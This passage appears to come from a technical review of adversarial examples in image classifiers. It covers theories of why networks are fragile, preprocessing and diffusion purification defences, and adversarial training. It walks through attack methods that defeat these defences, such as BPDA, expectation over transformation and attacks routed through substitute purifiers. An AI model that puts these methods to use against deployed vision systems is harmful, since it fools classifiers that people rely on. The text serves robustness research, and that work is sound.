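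*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether the patterns should be called features. Li and colleagues trained networks without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of an image, on versions of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned. In the worst case, training on the non-robust version gave 30.7% of the accuracy that training on natural images gave, while the robust version gave 79.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit training with labels. This is still consistent with the claim that classifiers trained with labels depend on the patterns.

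Another finding from the original paper has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robust" dataset, using a network trained on adversarial images to remove non-robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial images. Their analysis suggests that the network had still learned non-robust features from these images, so cleaning the training images is not enough to prevent this.

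### Features that share neurons

The evidence so far concerns patterns in images. Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per neuron, and many researchers think that a concept such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents thousands of concepts, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others:

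reading of concept j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other concepts i

Here aᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 when the two directions are at right angles.

Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and a "cat" reading below 0.2 has no effect on the network's output. An ordinary photograph contains perhaps three of those concepts at full strength, which adds 0.15 to "cat" and stays below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.5, which exceeds it. This is the linear explanation applied to concepts inside the network instead of pixels. It could explain why perturbations look like noise, since the attack combines many concepts that have nothing to do with cats.

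Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in three experiments. The first used toy networks trained to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Features can overlap more when they are rarely active at the same time, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so vulnerability depends on how features overlap as well as how much.

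In the second experiment, they trained the toy networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. This reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features in the robust network overlapped about half as much, on average, as features in the other.

The third used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a network of this size, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a few entries from a large dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images, but images made with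 a single gradient step activated only 2% more.

The toy experiments show that superposition and vulnerability to adversarial images each affect the other. The ResNet18 experiment shows only that training on adversarial images makes a network's internal numbers easier to reconstruct, which probably reflects a change in superposition but might have another cause. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that without a way to change superposition in a real network, they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

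*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses the way directions overlap to predict which perturbations should work best. In toy networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When a toy network had as many dimensions as classes, so that directions didn't need to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

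Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10, forcing the information through a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the final layer therefore can't be the main reason why a network with enough dimensions for its classes is vulnerable, though overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

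### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues start from the complete set of images that a network accepts as a given class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold:

PM = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. They sample the set by running gradient ascent from uniform random noise until p(c | x) passes 0.9.

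They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁ … λ_D are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Three equal variances give 3, and one non-zero variance gives 1. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 2.1² / 2.01, or about 2.2, because the third direction has little variance.

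The ratio averaged about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and was about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's results were similar even when the text it had to match was gibberish.

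Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people do. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment". They argue that if the cat region fills nearly all of pixel space, every image must lie close to it, including every photograph of a dog.

They make the argument precise with a simple model, in which a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

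(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring. The second term covers the other directions, in which only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. When d reaches 3,072, the first term vanishes, and Salvatore and colleagues put the total at about 50.

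They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images lay farther from those manifolds. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. The paper plots these trends but gives no correlation coefficients. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as deer (80) and dog (133), looked like the intended animals. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

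### Does high dimension cause fragility?

The results from the 18 networks don't show whether shrinking the manifolds raises robust accuracy. Training on adversarial images could cause both changes independently, and none of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce dimension.

The measurement also partly reflects the fragility it is meant to explain. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so a million samples of it would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. If a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat", the finished samples are still nearly pure noise, so their ratio must be high. The result does show that confident "cats" lie close to noise throughout pixel space, but this is as much a description of the fragility as a cause of it.

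An image can also fall below the 90% threshold just because the network's scores are scaled down. If one class in a two-class network leads by 3 points, its probability is 95%. Halving all the network's scores lowers this to 82%, so the image leaves the manifold, yet every label and the robust accuracy stay the same. Robust networks are less confident, typically giving 60% to 70% to images they label correctly, so some of the trend may reflect confidence instead of robustness.

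The ellipsoid model also doesn't explain why such small perturbations work. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by only 1.7. One of the 18 networks reached a robust accuracy of 43.21% with ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can apparently become much more robust while some of its classes still spread across nearly all of pixel space.

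The approach does have an advantage over earlier arguments that blamed high dimension. Those arguments usually concerned the number of pixels or the dimension of the data, which are the same for fragile and robust networks trained on the same images. The shape of a network's class regions, by contrast, depends on training, so researchers could try to change it.

### Telling the explanations apart

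Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and ordinary training teaches the network to use them. A network with limited room may store these patterns in overlapping directions, and many small pixel changes can then add up to a wrong answer. As a result, almost every image lies close to a region that the network assigns to another class. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. They suggest that the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful on real photographs.

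The explanations differ more in their predictions about what would make a network robust. If superposition is the main cause, a network that could store every feature in its own direction should become much more robust without any change to its training images. If non-robust features are the main cause, that network would still use the faint patterns in the photographs. Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks without overlap can't be used to decide between the explanations, because their task contained no faint patterns. Any change large enough to alter one of those networks' answers also altered the correct answer.

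More data and fewer wrong labels should reduce overfitting, which caused the fragility in Nakkiran's black and white pictures. Non-robust features should remain, because they do predict labels. CLIP was trained on an enormous dataset and is still easy to attack, which fits the non-robust features explanation better, although its training captions contained many errors.

To test exponential misalignment, researchers could train a network to have smaller class regions without using any adversarial images. If large regions make networks fragile, robust accuracy should then rise. The researchers would also have to check that the regions had not shrunk only because the network became less confident, which would not make any label harder to change.

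## Cleaning the image before it reaches the model

Random noise does far less harm to a classifier than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, so a perturbation has to be precise to work. A defender can try to destroy that precision, while keeping the picture intact, by processing every image before the model receives it. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. The defender can add this step to an existing classifier without retraining it, and doesn't need to know in advance which attack to expect.

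### Simple filters and their first results

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, which may include a faint perturbation. Smoothing averages each pixel with its neighbours. Reducing the colour depth rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, each level covers 32 steps. The usual budget of 8 steps lets an attacker change a red value of 110 to anything from 102 to 118. All of those values fall in the level from 96 to 127, so rounding erases the change. But a value of 120 can reach 128, which belongs to the next level, and rounding then turns a change of 8 steps into one of 32.

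Feature squeezing uses filters like these to detect attacks. It compares the model's answers for the original and filtered images and rejects the input if they differ too much.

Other methods add randomness. Random resizing enlarges a 299-by-299-pixel picture to a random size, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and pads the rest, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

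The first results for these defences looked good. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. In one of the nine papers, Chuan Guo and colleagues had compared cropping, JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, quilting and a method that deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The best of these kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they tried. In another, Cihang Xie and colleagues reported that, with random resizing, the model still labelled 32.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack. They thought an attack covering many more of the random combinations would be computationally impossible.

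### Gradient masking

Most of these defences made the attacker's gradients useless without removing the adversarial images, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues found three causes. Some filters, such as rounding, have gradients that are zero, undefined or wrong. Random defences produce a different gradient on every run, so a gradient computed for one run may be wrong for the next. Other defences run a network many times in a row, so the gradient is a product of many factors and can become tiny. Fifty factors of 0.5, for example, shrink it to less than a trillionth of its size.

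Evaluators can check for signs of masking. An attack that uses gradients should succeed more often than one that can't, and an attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step. With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed on every image, since it could replace the picture entirely. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is probably missing images that would fool the model, and the defence's score is weak evidence that the defence works.

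### Going backwards through a filter

Athalye and colleagues attacked non-differentiable filters with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It relies on the fact that a useful filter returns an image much like the one it receives, so g(x) ≈ x. Even if the filter's output changes in jumps, it roughly follows the input over larger distances. In its simplest form, the attack works as follows:

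1. Run the real filter on the current image x′, then run the classifier on the filtered image g(x′).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image. This involves only the classifier, so backpropagation works as usual.
3. Treat that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x′, as it would be if the filter had done nothing.
4. Take a PGD step on x′, clip the result to the budget and return to step 1.

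In symbols, the attack uses the approximation

∇L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

where the left-hand gradient is with respect to x and the right-hand one is with respect to u.

Suppose a filter rounds pixel values to the nearest quarter before they reach the two-pixel classifier from earlier. The pixels 0.6 and 0.4 both become 0.5, and "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded image the same, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD can't start. BPDA uses the classifier's own gradient instead, so it darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. After two steps of 0.1, the pixels are 0.4 and 0.6, which both still round to 0.5. The third step takes them to 0.3 and 0.7, which round to 0.25 and 0.75, and "dog" now leads by 0.75. A change of just over 0.225 per pixel would have been enough, which is only slightly more than the 0.2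 that brings the unfiltered classifier to a tie.

The stand-in for the filter can be any smooth function that behaves similarly. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attackers replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. The stand-in must be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was then attacking a different system. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

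For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that earlier produced the 3D-printed turtle.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially, each within the limits its designers had set.

| Defence | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
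|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Filters, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
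| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on images made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The last two rows show the defences that did not mask gradients, though the 15% applies to a budget about half the usual size. Against random resizing, averaging over the random combinations was practical. The attack produced its chosen label on every image, even when Athalye and colleagues counted only images that fooled the model ten times out of ten.

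Masking can mislead a defence's own designers, as it did with thermometer encoding. They combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the designers had trained the network against a weak attack. Their own tests had already shown a sign of masking, because images transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that used the network's gradients.

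Athalye and colleagues concluded that every new defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is final. Attackers have the easier task, because a defender claiming robustness has to show that no attack works, and a single successful attack refutes that claim.

### Defensive distillation and detectors

Defensive distillation masks gradients without a filter. It trains one network on images with ordinary labels, then trains a second on the first network's output probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a large number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. After training, the second network skips this division. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce much larger scores, so without the division the cross-entropy gradient often rounds to zero, as it does for other extremely confident models.

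*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes distillation as one of the strongest defences of its time. Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated it because its margin loss uses the scores before softmax.

Detectors are designed to recognise and reject adversarial images. The one in the table measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Its designers had not intended it as a defence, but had argued that it would be hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues showed that it missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten other detectors in 2017. An attacker who knows about such a detector can alter an image to manipulate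 its score, as with the detectors of unfamiliar images described earlier. Feature squeezing also can't detect an image that receives the same wrong label before and after filtering.

Qiu and colleagues designed a defence to break the assumptions behind BPDA and EOT. It combines a compression step that has no usable gradient with random distortions large enough that g(x) is no longer close to x. They report that 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT produced the attacker's chosen label less than 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they tailored the defence to these particular attacks and deliberately made the gradients harder to use. An attacker could use an approximation of the compression and distortion that is more accurate than the identity function. The test also covered only targeted attacks, so the model may have given other wrong labels more than 7% of the time.

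### Purifying with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a cleaner called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x′ with random noise:

noisy image = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. With DiffPure's CIFAR-10 settings, α is about 0.9 and the noise typically shifts a colour value by about 40 of the 255 steps, five times the largest change the attacker can make. The noise is meant to hide the perturbation so that the model rebuilds a natural picture without it. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. The noise must be strong enough to hide the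 perturbation without hiding the object as well.

DiffPure reportedly kept 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the best defences of other kinds reached about 65%. Later tests put DiffPure much lower:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | How the attack handled the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, run by Li and colleagues | Treated it as if it did nothing | 81.40% |
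| Nie and colleagues | Approximated its gradient with the adjoint method | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | Also attacked the intermediate images | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | Used a version with fewer steps | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Computed its full gradient | 45.83% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | Used the same random noise in the attack and the test | 23.7% |

Part of the gap comes from limited memory. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps, and DiffPure takes about a hundred. Nie and colleagues kept memory use low with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward. However, this method relies on a numerical solver whose errors can distort the gradient.

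A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This shorter version fits in memory, so Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed its gradient directly and used the resulting images against the full purifier. Under PGD, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with gradients from the adjoint method, but only 46.84% with gradients from the shorter version. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD with the same kind of gradient, leaving 63.60%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, instead computed the full purifier's exact gradient with gradient checkpointing, which takes more time because it stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest.

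Averaging over too few random draws also makes DiffPure look stronger. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured 71.9% robust accuracy when PGD used a single random draw at each step, and 59.3% when it averaged over several. Li and colleagues averaged over 20 draws in each of 200 steps, so they had to run and differentiate the whole purifier 4,000 times per image. Doubling the number of draws or steps made no real difference. Three different attacks now agree on a figure of about 46%. The remaining differences between them are too small to matter given that Li and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, tested only 512 images.

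### The effect of randomness

Even averaging over many draws doesn't fully solve the problem, according to Yuezhang and Wei. The averaged gradient is used to build an attack that fools the purifier on average, but the test uses one particular draw of the noise. Perturbations computed for two different draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, and an averaged perturbation had a similarity of 0.17 to the best one for the draw used in the test. When they fixed the noise so that the attack and the test used the same draw, robust accuracy fell to 23.7%.

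An attacker usually can't predict the noise, so 46% is the fairer estimate when the attacker can submit an image only once. The lower figure shows how much protection the cleaning provides without the help of randomness. It also matters when the attacker can keep trying, because an image that fools the purifier on 30% of draws of the noise has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions.

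Yuezhang and Wei also found that DiffPure moves adversarial images farther from the clean originals, contrary to what its designers had supposed. The average L2 distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. But with the noise fixed, the purifier mapped similar images to nearly the same output. A neighbourhood of radius 1.00 shrank to 0.24, which leaves an attacker less room to reach a decision boundary. Stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy. Using 50 noise steps reduced small changes to 30% of their size and gave 8.6% robust accuracy, while 150 steps reduced them to 20% and gave 35.3%. Diffusion purification therefore provides some real protection, but less than the first results suggested.

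Other cleaners did worse under exact or nearly exact gradients. Lee and Kim reduced accuracy under attack for GDMP, a diffusion purifier, from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06%. For DISCO, the learned cleaner that gave the most protection in Jia and colleagues' tests on commercial multimodal models, accuracy fell from 47.18% to 0%.

### Newer purifiers

An ordinary diffusion model learns to restore clean images from noisy copies, but it isn't trained on attacked images. Li and colleagues therefore trained theirs to restore clean images from noisy adversarial ones, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure.

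In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) clean images with a model that fills in hidden patches. Adversarial images make these reconstructions worse, so the cleaner adjusts the image's pixels until the reconstruction improves. They tested it with the same strong attack that Li and colleagues used, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws. Their best version scored 62.13% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.70% for Li and colleagues' purifier and 42.20% for DiffPure, although those two used a larger classifier.

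Dou and colleagues report that their method scores 75.83%, against 63.35% for adversarial training, but this comparison uses AutoAttack, which they acknowledge overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. With their purifier's lower score of 62.13%, the advantage disappears. A more specialised attack may reduce the score further, because the purifier runs an optimisation loop on every image it cleans, and similar loops in earlier defences hid gradients from attackers.

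### Compression that invents detail

Learned compression uses neural networks to encode and rebuild pictures. Some aim to stay as close as possible to the original pixels, which leaves blurry areas. Others aim for realism and fill in plausible detail, such as new leaves on a tree. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on ImageNet by compressing and rebuilding images before a ResNet-50 classified them, with an attack budget of 4/255. CRDR has an adjustable level of realism, and Hyperprior aims for accurate pixels. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly.

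| Cleaner | No attack | Attacker unaware of the cleaner | BPDA with the identity | BPDA with a trained imitation | Gradients through the cleaner, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 18.70 | 5.19 | 0.26 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 10.94 | 0.98 | 78.92 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 39.36 | 28.96 | 7.68 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 56.36 | 47.62 | 19.22 |

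The "trained imitation" is a second neural network that learned to copy the cleaner and has usable gradients. The last column comes from a smaller sample of 5,000 images. In that column, the attack on JPEG used a smooth version of the compression. The other attacks took ten steps.

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack that followed its real gradients for 400 steps did no damage, and replacing those gradients with random numbers gave almost the same result. An attack using gradients from the imitation needed only ten steps to fool the classifier on nearly every image.

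Attacks on CRDR worked best with the real gradients, so masking doesn't explain most of its resistance. The realistic version also preserves more accuracy on clean images, but this accounts for only part of its lead over the low-realism version. Under the 400-step attack, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the other kept 17%. Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps because realistic pictures look more like the photographs the classifier learned from, and because the invented detail may cover up what remains of the perturbation.

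This is still weak protection because the attack fooled the system on about four images out of five. The result also depends heavily on the number of attack steps. With only ten steps, the realistic version kept 36.10% robust accuracy. Räber and colleagues found similar robustness for CRDR and diffusion purifiers, but that comparison also used ten steps, so both may look stronger than they are. They also put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and it lowered the robust accuracy of every one.

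### One attack for many cleaners

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping the choice of cleaner secret gives any protection, using eight cleaners in front of the same ResNet-50. The attacker knew the classifier but not the cleaner, and computed one perturbation per image through a fast diffusion purifier that removes noise in three steps. The table shows how often the system mislabeled images with five of the cleaners, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

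| Cleaner | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack through the substitute purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter (smoothing) | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The attack through the substitute succeeded about 79% of the time, averaged over all eight cleaners, compared with about 16% for ordinary PGD. Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that different cleaners leave many of the same parts of an image sensitive to change, so a perturbation that survives a strong cleaner tends to survive others. But perturbations computed through a mean filter, a weaker cleaner, succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

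BPDA with the identity was much less effective against the diffusion purifiers, with 15.8% success on DiffPure. Filters and JPEG return something close to the original image, but diffusion changes even clean pictures considerably, so the assumption that g(x) ≈ x doesn't hold. This also explains why DiffPure looked so strong in earlier tests that used BPDA. Keeping the classifier secret as well would make the attack harder, but the experiment didn't test that.

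### Noise combined with filters

In the work described so far, the defender usually adds the cleaner to a classifier that is already trained. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) instead train the classifier with the cleaner in place. They add random noise, then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which keeps edges sharp by averaging neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar.

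They argue that noise and filters stop different kinds of perturbation. Noise works well when the adversarial images near a picture form thin threads, because a small random change easily moves an image off the thread. A filter works best when the adversarial images lie far from the original picture, because it pulls them back toward it. The table shows the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

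| Preprocessing | No attack | L∞ attack | L∞ attack averaged over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The combination gained more than the sum of its two parts' separate gains. But an attack that averaged over the noise halved its robust accuracy, which means that much of the apparent protection came from masked gradients.

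The method worked better when combined with adversarial training. It raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 64.40% to 73.08% under AutoAttack, and to 70.9% under a version that averages over the noise. Stalder and colleagues' largest model scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the best comparable model without such preprocessing. It scored 73.00% under the noise-averaging version, so the lead may not be real. The gain in efficiency is more convincing, because their model was about half the size and trained for less than a third as many epochs.

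Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter still masks some gradients. Under an attack they designed to go through the filter but leave out the noise, the method's unusually large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. At the standard budget, the preprocessing still improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack they tried. Their result doesn't contradict Räber and colleagues' finding that cleaning harms robust models, because those models had not been trained on cleaned images.

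### Protection against unaware attackers, and running costs

Cleaning works well against attackers who don't know about it. In Räber and colleagues' tests, a classifier protected by JPEG compression kept 65.68% accuracy against an attacker who had computed the perturbation on the unprotected classifier, about five points below its accuracy on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure made ordinary PGD almost harmless, although the same perturbations fooled the unprotected classifier every time. A filter that takes little compute can therefore stop someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a public model. It offers little protection once the attacker suspects a filter is there, because a perturbation computed through one public purifier often works against others.

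The running time depends mainly on the cleaner. Räber and colleagues measured the time to process 100 ImageNet pictures on one graphics card. The classifier alone took 0.5 seconds. CRDR added 1.5 seconds, so the whole system took four times as long. Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took over an hour, more than 7,200 times as long as the classifier. It would be too slow for a car or a busy website.

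Diffusion purifiers can be much faster if they remove the noise in fewer steps. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a sampler that adds no randomness while removing the noise. Reducing the number of steps from 100 to one lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.80% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at about 41%. With DiffPure's original sampler, clean accuracy with a single step was only 17.58%.

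## Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than its input, by training it on attacked images instead of ordinary ones. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, it kept the most accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and it did not mask gradients. Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

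### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer one belongs to the developer, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible, so training uses PGD:

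```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    x′ ← PGD attack on x, using the current weights θ and budget ε
    g  ← gradient of the average loss L(f(x′), y) with respect to θ
    θ  ← θ − η · g
```

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in each update. The attack has to run again for every batch, because images that fooled the model before an update may not fool it afterward.

In the two-pixel classifier from earlier, an attack with a budget of 0.1 moves both pixels to 0.5, which cuts the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 1.0 to 0.5. One training step on this attacked image, with a learning rate of 1, raises the lead on the original image to 1.38, and the worst attack within the budget can then reduce it only to 0.88. A step on the original image would have raised the lead to 1.28, and the worst attack could have reduced it to 0.77. That step would also have made the lead slightly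 more sensitive to pixel changes, whereas the adversarial step leaves the total sensitivity the same.

### Why it costs so much

Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in units of one forward pass through the network. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each PGD step takes about 2, because its backward pass computes gradients only for the image, not for the weights. Ten PGD steps therefore add 20 units, so training takes nearly eight times as much computation. With TRADES, a popular loss function described below, the total is 27 units, or nine times the ordinary amount.

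An attack with a single gradient step would bring the total down to about 5 units, but training can then collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. One step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget. During training, the loss can become curved so that the single step produces a harmless perturbation, while other perturbations within the budget still fool the network. The network's accuracy against PGD then falls to almost zero, although it still resists the single-step attack used in training.

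*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its single-step method collapsed in about half of all runs. With a guard that monitors training, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network, ResNet-18, reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Four unguarded runs would all avoid collapse about one time in 16, so the evidence that the guard works is still weak. The accuracy is a clear advance over two fast-training methods from 2020, which score 43% to 44% on RobustBench with a network of similar size.

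Another way to reduce computation is to use smaller pictures and a weaker attack for most of the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) first trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. Using three steps in the first stage too doubled that stage's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Shrinking the pictures cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two percentage points.

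### Robust overfitting and TRADES

Training for too long can make a network less robust, even when the training uses a strong attack. In robust overfitting, as Huang and colleagues describe it, robust accuracy on test images declines while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable. A developer who tracks only training loss and clean accuracy won't notice the decline. The usual precaution is to hold back some training images, attack them after every pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that classifies the attacked images most accurately.

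TRADES, a loss function from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The attacker now looks for the perturbation that changes the model's probabilities most, regardless of the correct label. In the two-pixel example, the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.73 to 0.62, which gives a divergence of 0.026. With β = 5, this adds 0.13 to the ordinary loss of 0.31.

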